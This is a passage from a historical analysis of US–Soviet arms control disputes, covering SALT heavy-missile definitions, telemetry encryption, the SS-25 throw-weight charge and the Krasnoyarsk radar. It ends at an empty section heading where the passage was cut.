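Melvin Laird, who had been defense secretary when Nixon signed SALT I, wrote in Reader's Digest that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties with the United States. Graybeal told the senators that Laird had stretched the facts considerably. Graybeal was right about the SS-19, which was neither a violation nor much of a secret. The Soviet Union had agreed to limit the size of its silos and not to convert light launchers into heavy ones. It kept to the silo limit. The SS-19 could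 breach the conversion ban only if "heavy" was defined to cover it, and the only definition that did so was the American one, which the Soviet Union had openly refused.

Article II could be read as either counting the SS-19 as a heavy missile or not. The SS-19 was 45 percent larger than the missile it replaced, so it was heavier in the ordinary sense. But the article did not forbid heavier missiles. It divided missiles into two classes, and in 1972 the only modern missile that both sides clearly classed as heavy was the SS-9, which was larger than the SS-19.

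There is good evidence for the better accusation, that the Soviet Union kept the gap open on purpose. It refused a numerical definition while developing a missile that the definition would have excluded, one of its advisers hinted at that missile's size, and Brezhnev had shown that he understood American worries about larger missiles. Deploying the SS-19 was circumvention if article II was meant to limit Soviet throw-weight, but not if it was meant only to keep missiles as large as the SS-9 out of smaller silos. Either way, the Americans had a fair idea of what was coming when they signed, so it is difficult to argue that they were tricked.

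Congress has a stronger claim to have been misled, though by American officials. According to the Heritage Foundation, Kissinger told a Senate hearing in 1972 that there was a specific "safeguard", a limit of 10 to 15 percent on increases in silo size. That was accurate about silos, but it would have given too much reassurance to a senator worried about missiles. Some senators were not reassured, including Henry Jackson, who complained in 1972, according to the Office of the Historian, that the agreements left the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in missile payload and allowed the Soviet Union to increase it.

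When the SS-19 appeared, members of Congress asked Graybeal whether it violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if it was not technically a violation. He conceded that some of the administration's explanations had suggested that the unilateral statement and other measures had the problem under control, but he insisted that such presentations could not change what the agreement meant. He was surely right, since a state cannot be bound by what the other government tells its own legislature. The complaint should have been directed at the US administration. Senator Edmund Muskie said there was a temptation to use unilateral statements to pick up a vote or two on the Senate floor.

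### The SALT II definition

SALT II defined a heavy ICBM by weight instead of volume. A missile was heavy if it had a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed in June 1979. On its own this definition would be circular, because it uses "light" to define "heavy". To avoid this, the negotiators attached an understanding to the treaty that identifies the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM in both launch-weight and throw-weight.

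Agreed statements then define the two measures. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles that carry the warheads, the devices that aim or release them, and any decoys and other aids for getting past missile defenses, along with the devices that release those aids. A device that releases several warheads without aiming them, or that aims only one, counts toward throw-weight unless it can add more than 1,000 meters per second to the speed of what it carries, presumably because it would then be working as another rocket stage.

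The definition settled that the SS-19 was a light missile and made it the upper limit for that class. The treaty kept the old ban on turning light launchers into heavy ones and also barred any new ICBM heavier than the SS-18. Percy complained that the United States had accepted the Soviet definition of a heavy missile. He was partly right, since the Soviet Union kept the SS-19. But the United States got a written dividing line between light and heavy missiles, which the Soviet delegation had refused to give it in 1972.

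The treaty does not give the SS-19's weight. The United States announced that it would use a launch-weight of 90,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms for its own new light missile, and the Soviet side said nothing. Senator John Glenn feared that this repeated the mistake of 1972. McCrory replied that the figures were limits for the American missile and that the United States had not presented them as the weights of the Soviet one. In 1972 the United States had tried to define what the Soviet Union could build, and it gained nothing when the Soviets refused or stayed silent. Its 1979 announcement covered only its own plans, which gave it a defense if the Soviets complained later.

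For Soviet missiles, American analysts still had to estimate the weights on both sides of the comparison from flight-test data, including telemetry that the Soviet Union could encrypt.

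## A ban on encryption that "impedes verification"

Telemetry from a missile test usually filled 40 to 60 radio channels, which reported the missile's speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and release of warheads, according to a March 1984 review of Soviet compliance by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

A foreign listener can work out a missile's weight by combining telemetry channels. An engine's thrust is roughly its propellant burn rate times its exhaust speed, which can be estimated from the type of fuel. An onboard accelerometer measures thrust divided by mass. If an engine burns 300 kilograms a second and the exhaust leaves at 2,700 meters per second, the thrust is 810,000 newtons. If the accelerometer reads 18 meters per second squared at liftoff, the missile weighs 45,000 kilograms. The signals also show when each stage drops away. The listener can repeat the calculation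 just before the last stage shuts down to get the weight of the payload plus a nearly empty stage, then subtract an estimate for the stage to get the throw-weight.

Radar can measure a missile's acceleration, but a heavy missile with a strong engine and a light one with a weak engine can fly the same path. Analysts can tell them apart by their fuel readings. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) quotes an American official as saying that if encryption hid the fuel flow, it would be hard to determine the missile's range, throw-weight and launch-weight.

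Most of SALT II did not depend on telemetry. Telemetry broadcasts also carried data that the treaty did not cover, especially on accuracy, which both militaries wanted to keep secret.

### The rule

Article XV of SALT II forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". A common understanding to the article, reprinted in NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979), applies the ban to telemetry. Each side may transmit its test data however it likes, including in encrypted form, but may not deliberately deny telemetric information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The text lists no telemetry channels and does not define how much difficulty counts as impeding. A staff report on the treaty, quoted by FAS, acknowledged that there were "no agreed criteria".

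The testing state therefore had to choose what to encrypt without knowing what the other side could learn from its own radars and satellites. The other side knew afterwards whether it was missing information, but could not prove it without describing its sensors.

The text is also unclear about intent. One agreed statement defines deliberate concealment as measures carried out "deliberately to hinder" verification, so a state that encoded its fuel readings only to protect an engine design might not be in breach. The common understanding seems to require only that the denial be deliberate and that it impede verification, which would put the same state in breach. Article XVII gives the first reading some support, because it refers cases of "unintended impeding of verification" to the Standing Consultative Commission for discussion.

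### Why the wording stayed vague

In July 1977 a White House committee decided to push for a ban on every form of telemetry denial, including "encapsulation", in which the missile drops its recorded data in a capsule. CIA director Stansfield Turner reserved judgment on whether to propose this to Moscow yet, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that, for reasons of secrecy, Washington forbade its negotiators to mention telemetry to the Soviets for several years, until a Soviet negotiator brought it up.

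The Carter administration gave up on a total ban, partly because its negotiators thought the Soviets would never accept one and partly because it would have bound the United States too. American testers had encrypted data from some shorter-range missiles and a single-warhead ICBM, and had also used capsules.

The two sides could have listed the data that neither would encrypt. In *SALT Shakers*, Miller blames the lack of a list on both governments' wish to keep the right to encrypt and on American reluctance to disclose what the United States could intercept. But the United States seems to have offered something close to a list. *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* (Beecher, 1978) reports that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went to Moscow that October with a proposal for a written understanding on which test data the two sides could encrypt. The Soviets rejected it, and Turner called for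 a total ban only after that. If Beecher's sources were right, the Soviet Union turned down in 1978 much the same clarification it requested five years later.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union had begun to encrypt data that mattered to the treaty. On 29 July 1978 it heavily encrypted data from an SS-18 test, including, for the first time, information that helped the United States estimate throw-weight. It did so again on 21 December, while Vance was meeting Foreign Minister Gromyko. The next day, Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that Gromyko accepted an obligation on telemetry and was willing to leave disputes to the Commission. But Gromyko had not acknowledged that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification.

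Vance then told Gromyko that the July practice would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" this, Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978). The Soviet ambassador later accepted an American note that applied the same judgment to both tests.

The Soviet Union's silence did not bind it to this American interpretation, just as it had not bound it to the American definition of a heavy missile in 1972. But the American case was stronger this time, because the Soviet Union had accepted the rule itself and the United States had given it two examples, with dates, of what it considered a breach. According to the United States, the Soviet side also said at the Vienna summit in June 1979 that information about parameters covered by the treaty must not be encrypted.

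A third coded SS-18 test, in April 1979, caused a dispute in Washington. A conservative journalist said that the Soviets had encoded 29 of 31 channels. According to *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (Kaiser, 1979), Carter administration officials said that the test came before the two sides had agreed on encoding, and that they did not mind encryption on an old missile. A Senate aide asked how they could be sure the missile was old if the code hid some of the data that would show it. The officials answered that other sensors could recognize a familiar missile. That may have been true of the SS-18, but their answer would be less reassuring for a missile that differed only slightly from an old one.

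Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, thought the clause was defective from the start. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he calls it a "Catch 22" because the Soviets promised not to encrypt data relevant to the treaty's provisions, then refused to include the provisions the Americans wanted. He concluded that the promise was meaningless. That overstates the problem, because SALT II did limit launch-weight and throw-weight, and the promise covered the data needed to check those limits. But Rowny was right that the ban on encryption could be no broader than the treaty's other limits. A flat ban would have avoided the argument over which data were relevant.

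### The deadlock

The Soviet Union had encoded some channels since the mid-1970s. Robinson reported that the United States raised this in the Standing Consultative Commission under SALT I and that the Soviets then stopped until the 1978 tests. Paul Warnke, who had led the American delegation, expected the same procedure to deal with any trouble under SALT II.

Encryption rose sharply around 1981. The exact level was classified, but FAS cites reports that 30 to 98 percent of the telemetry from two new ICBMs and a new submarine missile was encrypted. The Reagan administration reportedly hesitated for months to complain because it did not want to lend legitimacy to a treaty it had refused to ratify. It finally raised the matter in 1983.

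1. The United States said that Soviet encryption was impeding verification.
2. The Soviet Union denied this, but said it could discuss the subject if the Americans would indicate which channels they needed.
3. The United States refused. According to FAS's official sources, it replied that the Soviets already knew. A secret American report of 1984, described by Gertz (1985), in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*, gave a different reason: an answer would have shown the Soviets the limits of American electronic collection.
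4. Without a list, the Soviet Union could keep insisting that it had encoded nothing relevant, and the United States could not point to a specific missing reading.
5. The encryption continued. In February 1985 the White House again called it deliberate impeding and noted that it had gone on "despite U.S. requests for corrective action".

The two American reasons are hard to reconcile, since naming the channels would have done little harm if the Soviets already knew them. The accounts may describe slightly different questions. According to FAS, the Soviets asked what the Americans needed, which anyone could partly work out from the treaty's limits. According to Gertz, they asked what the Americans could not pick up, which is more sensitive.

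FAS urged the United States to name the channels, arguing that this would not compromise intelligence any further if the Soviets were already blocking them. That argument is incomplete, because calling a coded channel essential also reveals that no other sensor supplies the same information. But the secret report said that the United States normally had no alternative source of data on the new missiles, and that "we must assume the Soviets are aware" of this. On that assumption, there was not much left to protect. The United States could at least have named the quantities it could not calculate, such as throw-weight, without saying which channels it used.

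The Soviet request was not entirely straightforward either, because Soviet officials knew from the notes and conversations of 1978 and 1979 that the United States objected to losing data on throw-weight. They could have left the channels carrying that data unencrypted without waiting for a full list.

### What the encryption was for

The most damaging explanation is that the Soviet Union was hiding a violation. Encryption was heaviest on the SS-25, a missile that the United States considered illegal partly because of its throw-weight. But a government that only wanted to keep its military secrets would also encode its newest missile most heavily, so this pattern is weak evidence of motive. A record of which channels the Soviets encoded would be better evidence, because a state hiding an illegal throw-weight would have to encode fuel flow, which a state guarding only its missiles' accuracy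 would have little reason to hide. The published sources do not give this breakdown for tests after 1981. If the highest estimates were right, the Soviets were encoding nearly everything, which is more than they needed to encode to protect data on accuracy.

Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, offered another explanation. He told the Washington Post that his "subjective view" was that the Soviets raised encryption levels once the United States made it clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The timing is consistent with this, as is a remark by a Soviet commissioner that Gertz found in the secret report. Asked about a test of the SS-25, the commissioner denied concealing data, then added that the two sides "have no strict obligations to act in accordance" with an unratified treaty. But the Soviet Union was also testing new missiles in those years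 and would probably have encoded more anyway. Earle's explanation also cannot account for the SS-18 tests of 1978, when both governments still expected the treaty to be ratified.

Ordinary secrecy probably explains the practice as a whole, but Earle's explanation is still the most plausible one for the sharp rise in encryption. It does not fully excuse the Soviet Union, which had told the United States that it would abide by SALT II's provisions, according to the Reagan Library. But it weakens the legal charge, which covered only encryption before 1981. The administration's published summary cites no particular test from those years, and the heavy encryption came later.

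FAS concluded in 1984 that the United States was "probably justified" in alleging a violation, but allowed that the Soviets might honestly see it differently. Miller pointed out that the problem was at least correctable, since the Soviets could encode less on the next test.

### START and New START

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, START required each side to take measurements on board during every ICBM and submarine-launched missile flight test, broadcast them without encryption apart from limited exceptions, and hand over copies of the tapes, along with acceleration profiles and the data needed to interpret them. The treaty's definition of telemetry included data "recorded for subsequent recovery". This covered the capsules that had worried Robinson's sources in 1979, when the Soviets were reportedly developing a "tape bucket" that would parachute to earth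 with the data.

Telemetry was useful under START because the treaty capped each side's total throw-weight at 3,600 metric tons, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted. Neither side had to show any longer that encryption was impeding verification. Under the telemetry protocol published by FAS, the testing state had to identify any periods with a missing or poor recording, and the receiving state had to give formal notice if it found the tapes incomplete or unusable. The parties could still disagree about a tape's quality, but both would have the tape, and complaining about a gap in it revealed much less than complaining about a failed interception.

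Russia resisted carrying these duties over into New START, and the dispute delayed the treaty's completion. The case for full access was weaker because New START had no throw-weight limit. The treaty annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense provided for exchanges of data on an agreed number of launches and excluded data from reentry vehicles. *Land and Sea Exchange*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that in one round each side gave the other data on a single launch from 2012.

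Critics at The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, objected that New START allowed encryption on the other flights and that Russia would probably share data from aging missiles instead of new ones. It was reasonable to worry about how much the United States would learn about Russian weapons, but there was much less reason to worry about verification, since the treaty mainly limited numbers.

The two sides also had to agree each year on which launches the exchanges would cover. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it refused to meet in the treaty's consultative commission to agree on the launches, and the State Department announced that the United States would not provide telemetry unilaterally, according to Inside Defense. Since New START expired, no treaty has restricted how much of their test data the two countries encrypt.

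## Five per cent limits and the SS-25 missile

SALT II's definition of a heavy missile limited the size of light missiles, but it did not stop either side from replacing old missiles with better ones of the same size. A separate rule restricted replacements, and compliance depended on differences of 5 percent in weights that the other side could only estimate. In 1983 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-25, which the United States said broke this rule.

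### The rule on new types

The Carter administration first proposed to ban all new types of ICBM, according to the Washington Post. The Soviets refused, and the two sides settled on one new type each. The United States could go ahead with its planned MX missile, while the Soviet Union had to choose between a new missile with several warheads and one with a single warhead. Ralph Earle, the American negotiator, later called the limit only "a gesture" toward the restraint on quality that Washington had hoped for.

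Article IV of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* bars both sides from testing or deploying any type of ICBM that had not flown by 1 May 1979, apart from one new light type each. Agreed statements and understandings, which FAS has published with the treaty, explain what makes a missile new. It has to differ from the ICBMs that had already flown in at least one of these respects:

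- the number of stages;
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage;
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent.

A missile that differed from an old one only in throw-weight would therefore count as new, while one with new engines, guidance and warhead would count as old if its measurements stayed within the limits. A missile 6 percent lighter than its predecessor counts as new, as does one 6 percent heavier. The main exception is a missile that weighs less because it carries fewer warheads or decoys.

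The negotiators knew that a missile's weight can change from one test to the next. They let each side adjust its one permitted new type until the twenty-fifth launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. The 5 percent limit applied from that point. Measurements from the last twelve of those launches could differ from one another by up to 10 percent. The treaty made no such allowance for the older missiles and did not list their weights. The Soviet Union would not disclose them either, so the United States had to estimate the weights of both the old missile and its replacement.

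### New missile or modernized SS-13?

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, which carried several warheads, and told the United States that this was its one new type. A few months later it began testing the SS-25, a single-warhead missile that a truck could carry. The Soviet government said that the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s deployed only in small numbers. In June 1985 it declared, "There exists no second new type of a Soviet strategic missile," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

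American officials became more certain over time. According to the Reagan Library, the administration called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" in January 1984, and a year later the White House called it "convincing". In October 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the missile "an unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, added that it "doesn't look anything like the SS-13". That December a secret report said that more than 20 flight tests had shown the SS-25 to be "a completely different missile", according to Gertz (1986), in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*.

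Nitze and the secret report may both have been right, but neither statement shows a breach, because the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a completely different missile with the SS-13's measurements. The important charge was that the SS-25 had about 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13. This figure appeared in the secret report, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also gave it in public.

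Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. According to Steven Miller's *SALT Shakers*, the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, had raised a similar doubt in 1984, when it reported that the United States had less solid intelligence about the SS-13 than about newer and more important Soviet missiles. The group had an interest in defending the treaty, but its point is plausible, because intelligence agencies had little reason to study a missile that the Soviet Union had barely deployed.

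The Soviet Union could have published the SS-13's weight without revealing much about its current forces, so its failure to do so counts somewhat against it. In the mid-1970s it had supplied information to settle American doubts about some new silos. But Miller says that Moscow later refused to discuss compliance with SALT II at all because the United States would not ratify it, which could also explain its silence about the missile's weight.

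The Soviet government also said that Washington had invented the charge to justify the MX and the Midgetman, a planned single-warhead missile that would have been a second new American type. Reagan did reserve the right to match the SS-25 with a new missile, but his wish for the Midgetman had no effect on how much the SS-25 could carry.

The SS-25 first flew after 1981, so by American reckoning it could break only a political commitment, whatever its throw-weight. The treaty would in any case have expired at the end of 1985. In June 1986, Weinberger said that the Soviets had deployed 72 SS-25s, "each one a violation".

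Miller summed up the dispute: "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." Both governments knew roughly how big the SS-19 was but disagreed about the word "heavy". With the SS-25, they accepted the same 5 percent limit but disagreed about two weights. A good enough measurement could have settled that disagreement, but only if they were weighing the same parts. A government that counted an aiming device in one missile's throw-weight but not the other's would have created part of the gap by using inconsistent definitions.

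### What the estimates could show

A measured gap of 50 percent proves less the larger the possible errors in the two estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that the typical error (one standard deviation) is 15 percent for the SS-13 estimate and 10 percent for the SS-25 estimate.

The rule concerns the ratio of the two weights, and taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. If the two errors are independent, they combine as √(0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.18. The estimated ratio therefore has a typical error of about 18 percent, more than three times the 5 percent limit.

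The natural logarithm of a measured ratio of 1.50 is 0.405, and that of the 1.05 limit is 0.049. The distance between them is 0.357, or about two typical errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and the analyst starts with no preference for any ratio, the chance that the true increase is within the limit is roughly 2 percent. If the measured increase is only 10 percent, the distance is about a quarter of a typical error, and the chance rises to about 40 percent.

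The table repeats the calculation for other measured differences. Its last column doubles the error on the old missile.

| Measured increase in throw-weight | Chance that the true increase is 5% or less | Chance that the true difference is within 5% in either direction | Chance of 5% or less if the old missile's error is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 22% | 56% |
| 10% | 40% | 19% | 44% |
| 25% | 17% | 10% | 29% |
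| 50% | 2% | 2% | 13% |

The third column applies the rule as written, without the exceptions for lighter missiles. Even if the two missiles appear to weigh exactly the same, there is only a 22 percent chance that they are within 5 percent of each other. With errors of this size, no measurement could have shown that a modernized missile was lawful. The limit was workable only against large changes, such as 50 percent.

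More tests of the SS-25 would not have helped much in a close case. If 20 flights had reduced the error on the new missile from 10 percent to 2 percent, then for a measured difference of 10 percent, the chance that the true increase was within the limit would have fallen only from 40 to 38 percent, because nearly all of the remaining error would have come from the SS-13. The administration became more confident as the SS-25 tests accumulated, but those tests could not reduce the uncertainty about the older missile.

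A poor estimate of the SS-13 could undermine even the case based on a 50 percent gap. If the typical error on that missile was 30 percent, the chance of an innocent explanation rises from 2 to 13 percent, which is too high for an "unquestionable" violation. The Arms Control Association's doubt was therefore serious, though the error would have to be much larger than 15 percent to make a real difference.

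Hypothetical numbers can also illustrate Akhromeyev's reply. If the Americans estimated the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150, true values of 120 and 126 would put the SS-25 exactly on the five per cent limit. The SS-13's true throw-weight would then be 20 per cent above the American estimate, and the SS-25's 16 per cent below. Neither error is outlandish, but the Americans would have had to make both, each in the direction that helped the Soviet Union.

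Treating all ratios as equally likely at the start is also an assumption. Soviet designers who wanted to use all the growth the treaty allowed would have aimed for an increase of about 5 percent. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between an increase of exactly 5 percent and one of exactly 50 percent. With the original errors of 15 and 10 percent, a measured increase of 50 percent would leave a 12 percent chance that the true increase was 5 percent.

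The American charge was probably right if the 50 percent estimate was even roughly as accurate as assumed here. Making the same charge over a gap of 10 percent would have been reckless.

### The second charge

SALT II had another rule for single-warhead missiles of existing types. If such a missile had a device for aiming its reentry vehicle, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Without this rule, a state could have deployed a missile with one small warhead and a lot of spare capacity, then quickly added more warheads.

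The United States used this rule to attack the Soviet defense. If the SS-25 was a new type, it exceeded the number of new types allowed. If it was an SS-13, the administration said, its reentry vehicle was too light. This was a clever argument because the second charge did not depend on the SS-13's weight, which was the weakest American estimate.

But in January 1984 the second charge rested on "the one test for which data are available". The White House reaffirmed it a year later without citing further tests, although it cited two years of testing for the charge that the missile was new. The second charge also depended on an accurate estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight, a figure Akhromeyev disputed. If analysts put the reentry vehicle at 450 kilograms and the throw-weight at 1,000, the reentry vehicle would make up 45 percent of the throw-weight. If the true throw-weight was 16 percent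 lower, as in the example above, the share would be 54 percent and the missile would comply.

Soviet encryption of the test data made both charges harder to check. The administration complained that the encryption impeded verification and also claimed to have convincing evidence about the missile. The two claims are compatible, since radar and the unencrypted channels might have been enough to reveal a 50 percent gap but not a small one.

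### Declared weights under START

The START negotiators replaced much of this estimation with declared figures. The treaty, reprinted in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1991), lists the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types. The list covers types that existed in 1991, not what counted as new in 1979, so it was not a Soviet admission of cheating. The Soviet names in the list, RS-12 for the SS-13 and RS-12M for the SS-25, are consistent with the claim that the SS-25 was a version of the SS-13, but a government making that claim would naturally choose a name like RS-12M.

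The two sides also exchanged data on their forces as of September 1990. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, they agreed on a throw-weight for each existing type and rounded it to the nearest 50 kilograms. Each side also had to exhibit its missiles so that the other could measure them and check the declared technical data. Rounding can shift a figure by up to 25 kilograms, which is 5 percent of a 500-kilogram throw-weight. The agreed figures might have been too coarse to enforce SALT II's limit on a small missile, but they were easily precise enough to distinguish an increase of 5 percent from one of 50.

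START also changed the definition of throw-weight for later missiles. Under SALT II, throw-weight was the total weight of what a missile carried, so a state could keep the figure down by testing with a light load. START's *Throw-Weight Protocol* required a state to demonstrate, for each new type of ICBM, a throw-weight at least as great as the calculated maximum that the missile could deliver to 11,000 kilometers.

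The United States had the agreed figures when it reviewed its old accusations in a March 1993 report to Congress. The report still listed the SS-25 among the most clear-cut Soviet violations, according to the physicist David Hafemeister in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The government would have found this hard to defend if the figures had put the two missiles within 5 percent of each other, and in 1990 it had already withdrawn a charge about Soviet nuclear tests after better measurements. The listing supports the American case only indirectly, since the government may not have checked the old finding against the new data. Hafemeister, who had worked for the Senate committee that requested the report, complained of its "poor scholarship" but did not dispute its finding on the SS-25.

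## The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American satellites photographed a half-built radar in central Siberia, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. The dispute was about its purpose, because the ABM Treaty allowed a radar of that size in that place for some uses and banned it for others. Nobody disputed its location or orientation, which were far easier to measure than the weights in the SS-25 case that American analysts could only estimate.

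### Why the treaty limited radars

A missile defense needs interceptors, launchers, and radars that find incoming warheads and direct the interceptors toward them. The radars take the longest to build. Nitze and Timbie reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in their September 1988 *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and the Secretary* that both sides had recognized this in 1972 and had limited radars for that reason. If one side began building large radars across its territory, the other would have years to react before the defense was ready.

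Both governments also wanted radars to warn them of a missile attack, and a warning radar can be hard to tell from one that helps to shoot missiles down. Article VI(b) therefore requires new early-warning radars to be "along the periphery" of a party's national territory and face outward. A border radar facing outward cannot track warheads that have flown past it, so it is of little use for defending the interior. A radar deep inland can track them for longer.

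Agreed Statement F adds a rule for large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. It applies when a radar's average emitted power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square meters, exceeds three million. The text published by FAS bans such radars unless they are at permitted missile-defense sites or test ranges, serve as warning radars under article VI, are used for "tracking objects in outer space", or serve as national technical means. The size threshold was easy to apply in this case. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives the transmitting antenna of this type of radar as 30 by 40 meters, or 1,200 square meters, so an average power of only 2,500 watts would have brought it to the limit.

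The ambiguity came from the treaty's exemptions for space tracking and national technical means, which did not restrict a radar's location. A radar for tracking satellites could legally stand in central Siberia and face in any direction, but an early-warning radar on the same spot was illegal, even though a radar that can detect a warhead in space can usually detect a satellite too.

### What the photographs showed

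The National Photographic Interpretation Center's secret report *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), named after the nearest town, put the site about 760 kilometers from the closest border. The antennas faced northeast across Siberia. The border in that direction was 4,600 kilometers away, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains Reagan's 1988 instructions to his negotiators. If this was an early-warning radar, it broke both requirements of article VI(b).

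The Krasnoyarsk radar looked very much like a warning radar. Its transmitter building was as long and as high as the one at Sary-Shagan, which analysts had already identified as part of a warning radar, and its receiver would match those at three other warning sites. It would also close a gap that the existing Soviet radars left toward the northeast.

The angle of the antennas was another clue. The table combines the interpretation center's angles with the wavelengths that Podvig gives for each type of radar.

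| Radar | Use | Antenna tilt | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Disputed | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Pechora and others of its type | Early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, warning version | Early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, satellite version | Space tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° in combination | 1.5–2 m |
| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | Managing a missile defense | 25° | About 0.1 m |
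| Pushkino, near Moscow | Guiding interceptors | 30° | About 0.01 m |

The 20-degree tilt of the antennas at Krasnoyarsk proves little by itself, since some satellite-tracking antennas had the same tilt. But the Soviet Union tracked satellites with sets of antennas at four angles, which together covered the sky. Every antenna at Krasnoyarsk pointed low, toward the part of the sky where an approaching missile first appears.

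### The space-tracking claim

The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a secret American report to describe the exchange. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides had settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft and help verify that both sides were keeping their obligations in space. He was thus claiming both exemptions that do not restrict a radar's location.

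Ellis replied that a radar at Krasnoyarsk could not see Soviet spacecraft enter orbit or land. By 1988 American officials accepted that it might occasionally track some satellites in medium-to-high orbits, but pointed out that other Soviet radars could do this better. Soviet officials had also suggested that the beam would point higher than the face of the antenna. The Americans answered that the antenna was still built to watch the horizon.

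The Soviet explanation had some basis. Podvig writes that the 1972 Soviet plan for an early-warning system also gave the warning radars the task of tracking objects in space. But the exemption only makes sense if it depends on a radar's main purpose. If a secondary task were enough, nearly every large warning radar would qualify and article VI(b) would restrict almost nothing.

The Federation of American Scientists wrote in its 1984 review that the dispute came down to the interpretation of intent. It did, and the photographs were already good evidence of that intent. The Soviet government was building an enormous radar where it could hardly do the job claimed for it but was well placed to give warning. The charge that the radar violated the treaty was sound before any Soviet document confirmed it. Podvig's history has since settled the point by showing that the Soviet government approved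 the radar in September 1979 as part of the next stage of its early-warning network.

### Who knew

Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a 1995 book by two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. By their account, officials debated the site at length. A place like Norilsk, in the far north, would have complied with the treaty, but it had harsh weather and nothing nearby to support construction. Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, mainly to save money. The book came out long after the radar had become an embarrassment, so it is not ideal evidence of what officials thought in 1979. But if they did weigh a compliant site against a cheaper one, they probably knew that the cheaper one would violate the treaty.

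The documentary evidence starts on 24 December 1986, when Vitaly Katayev, a specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote a reference note on a speech by Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA. In the translation published by the National Security Archive, Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" article VI(b), because its antenna faced across Soviet territory to cover the threat from the northeast. He added that the Americans had been disputing the space-tracking explanation.

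Soviet officials kept giving that explanation anyway. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, offered to dismantle the radar but still said it was designed to track "space objects", as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. A month later, over a private lunch in Geneva, he told the chief American delegate, William Burns, that the Soviets recognized the radar was in the wrong place, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

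Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the breach on 23 October 1989. He told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", openly violated the treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He had some reason to blame his predecessors because he wanted to clear the way for a new arms treaty. But Katayev had conceded the breach in private almost three years earlier, when he had no audience to please.

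Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, doubts that the leadership needed so long to learn the truth, because Shevardnadze had signed a policy paper on the radar in November 1987. The paper, published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, is less conclusive than Hoffman suggests. The six officials who signed it discussed what the United States might give them in return for action on the radar, without conceding a breach. But they dismissed "all other" American accusations as false, which suggests that they knew this one was different.

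So the radar was a case of cheating as well as a violation. Those who made the decision in 1979 very probably knew that it violated the treaty, and by the end of 1986 at the latest Soviet officials were defending the radar with an explanation their own specialists did not believe.

### Was it part of a nationwide defense?

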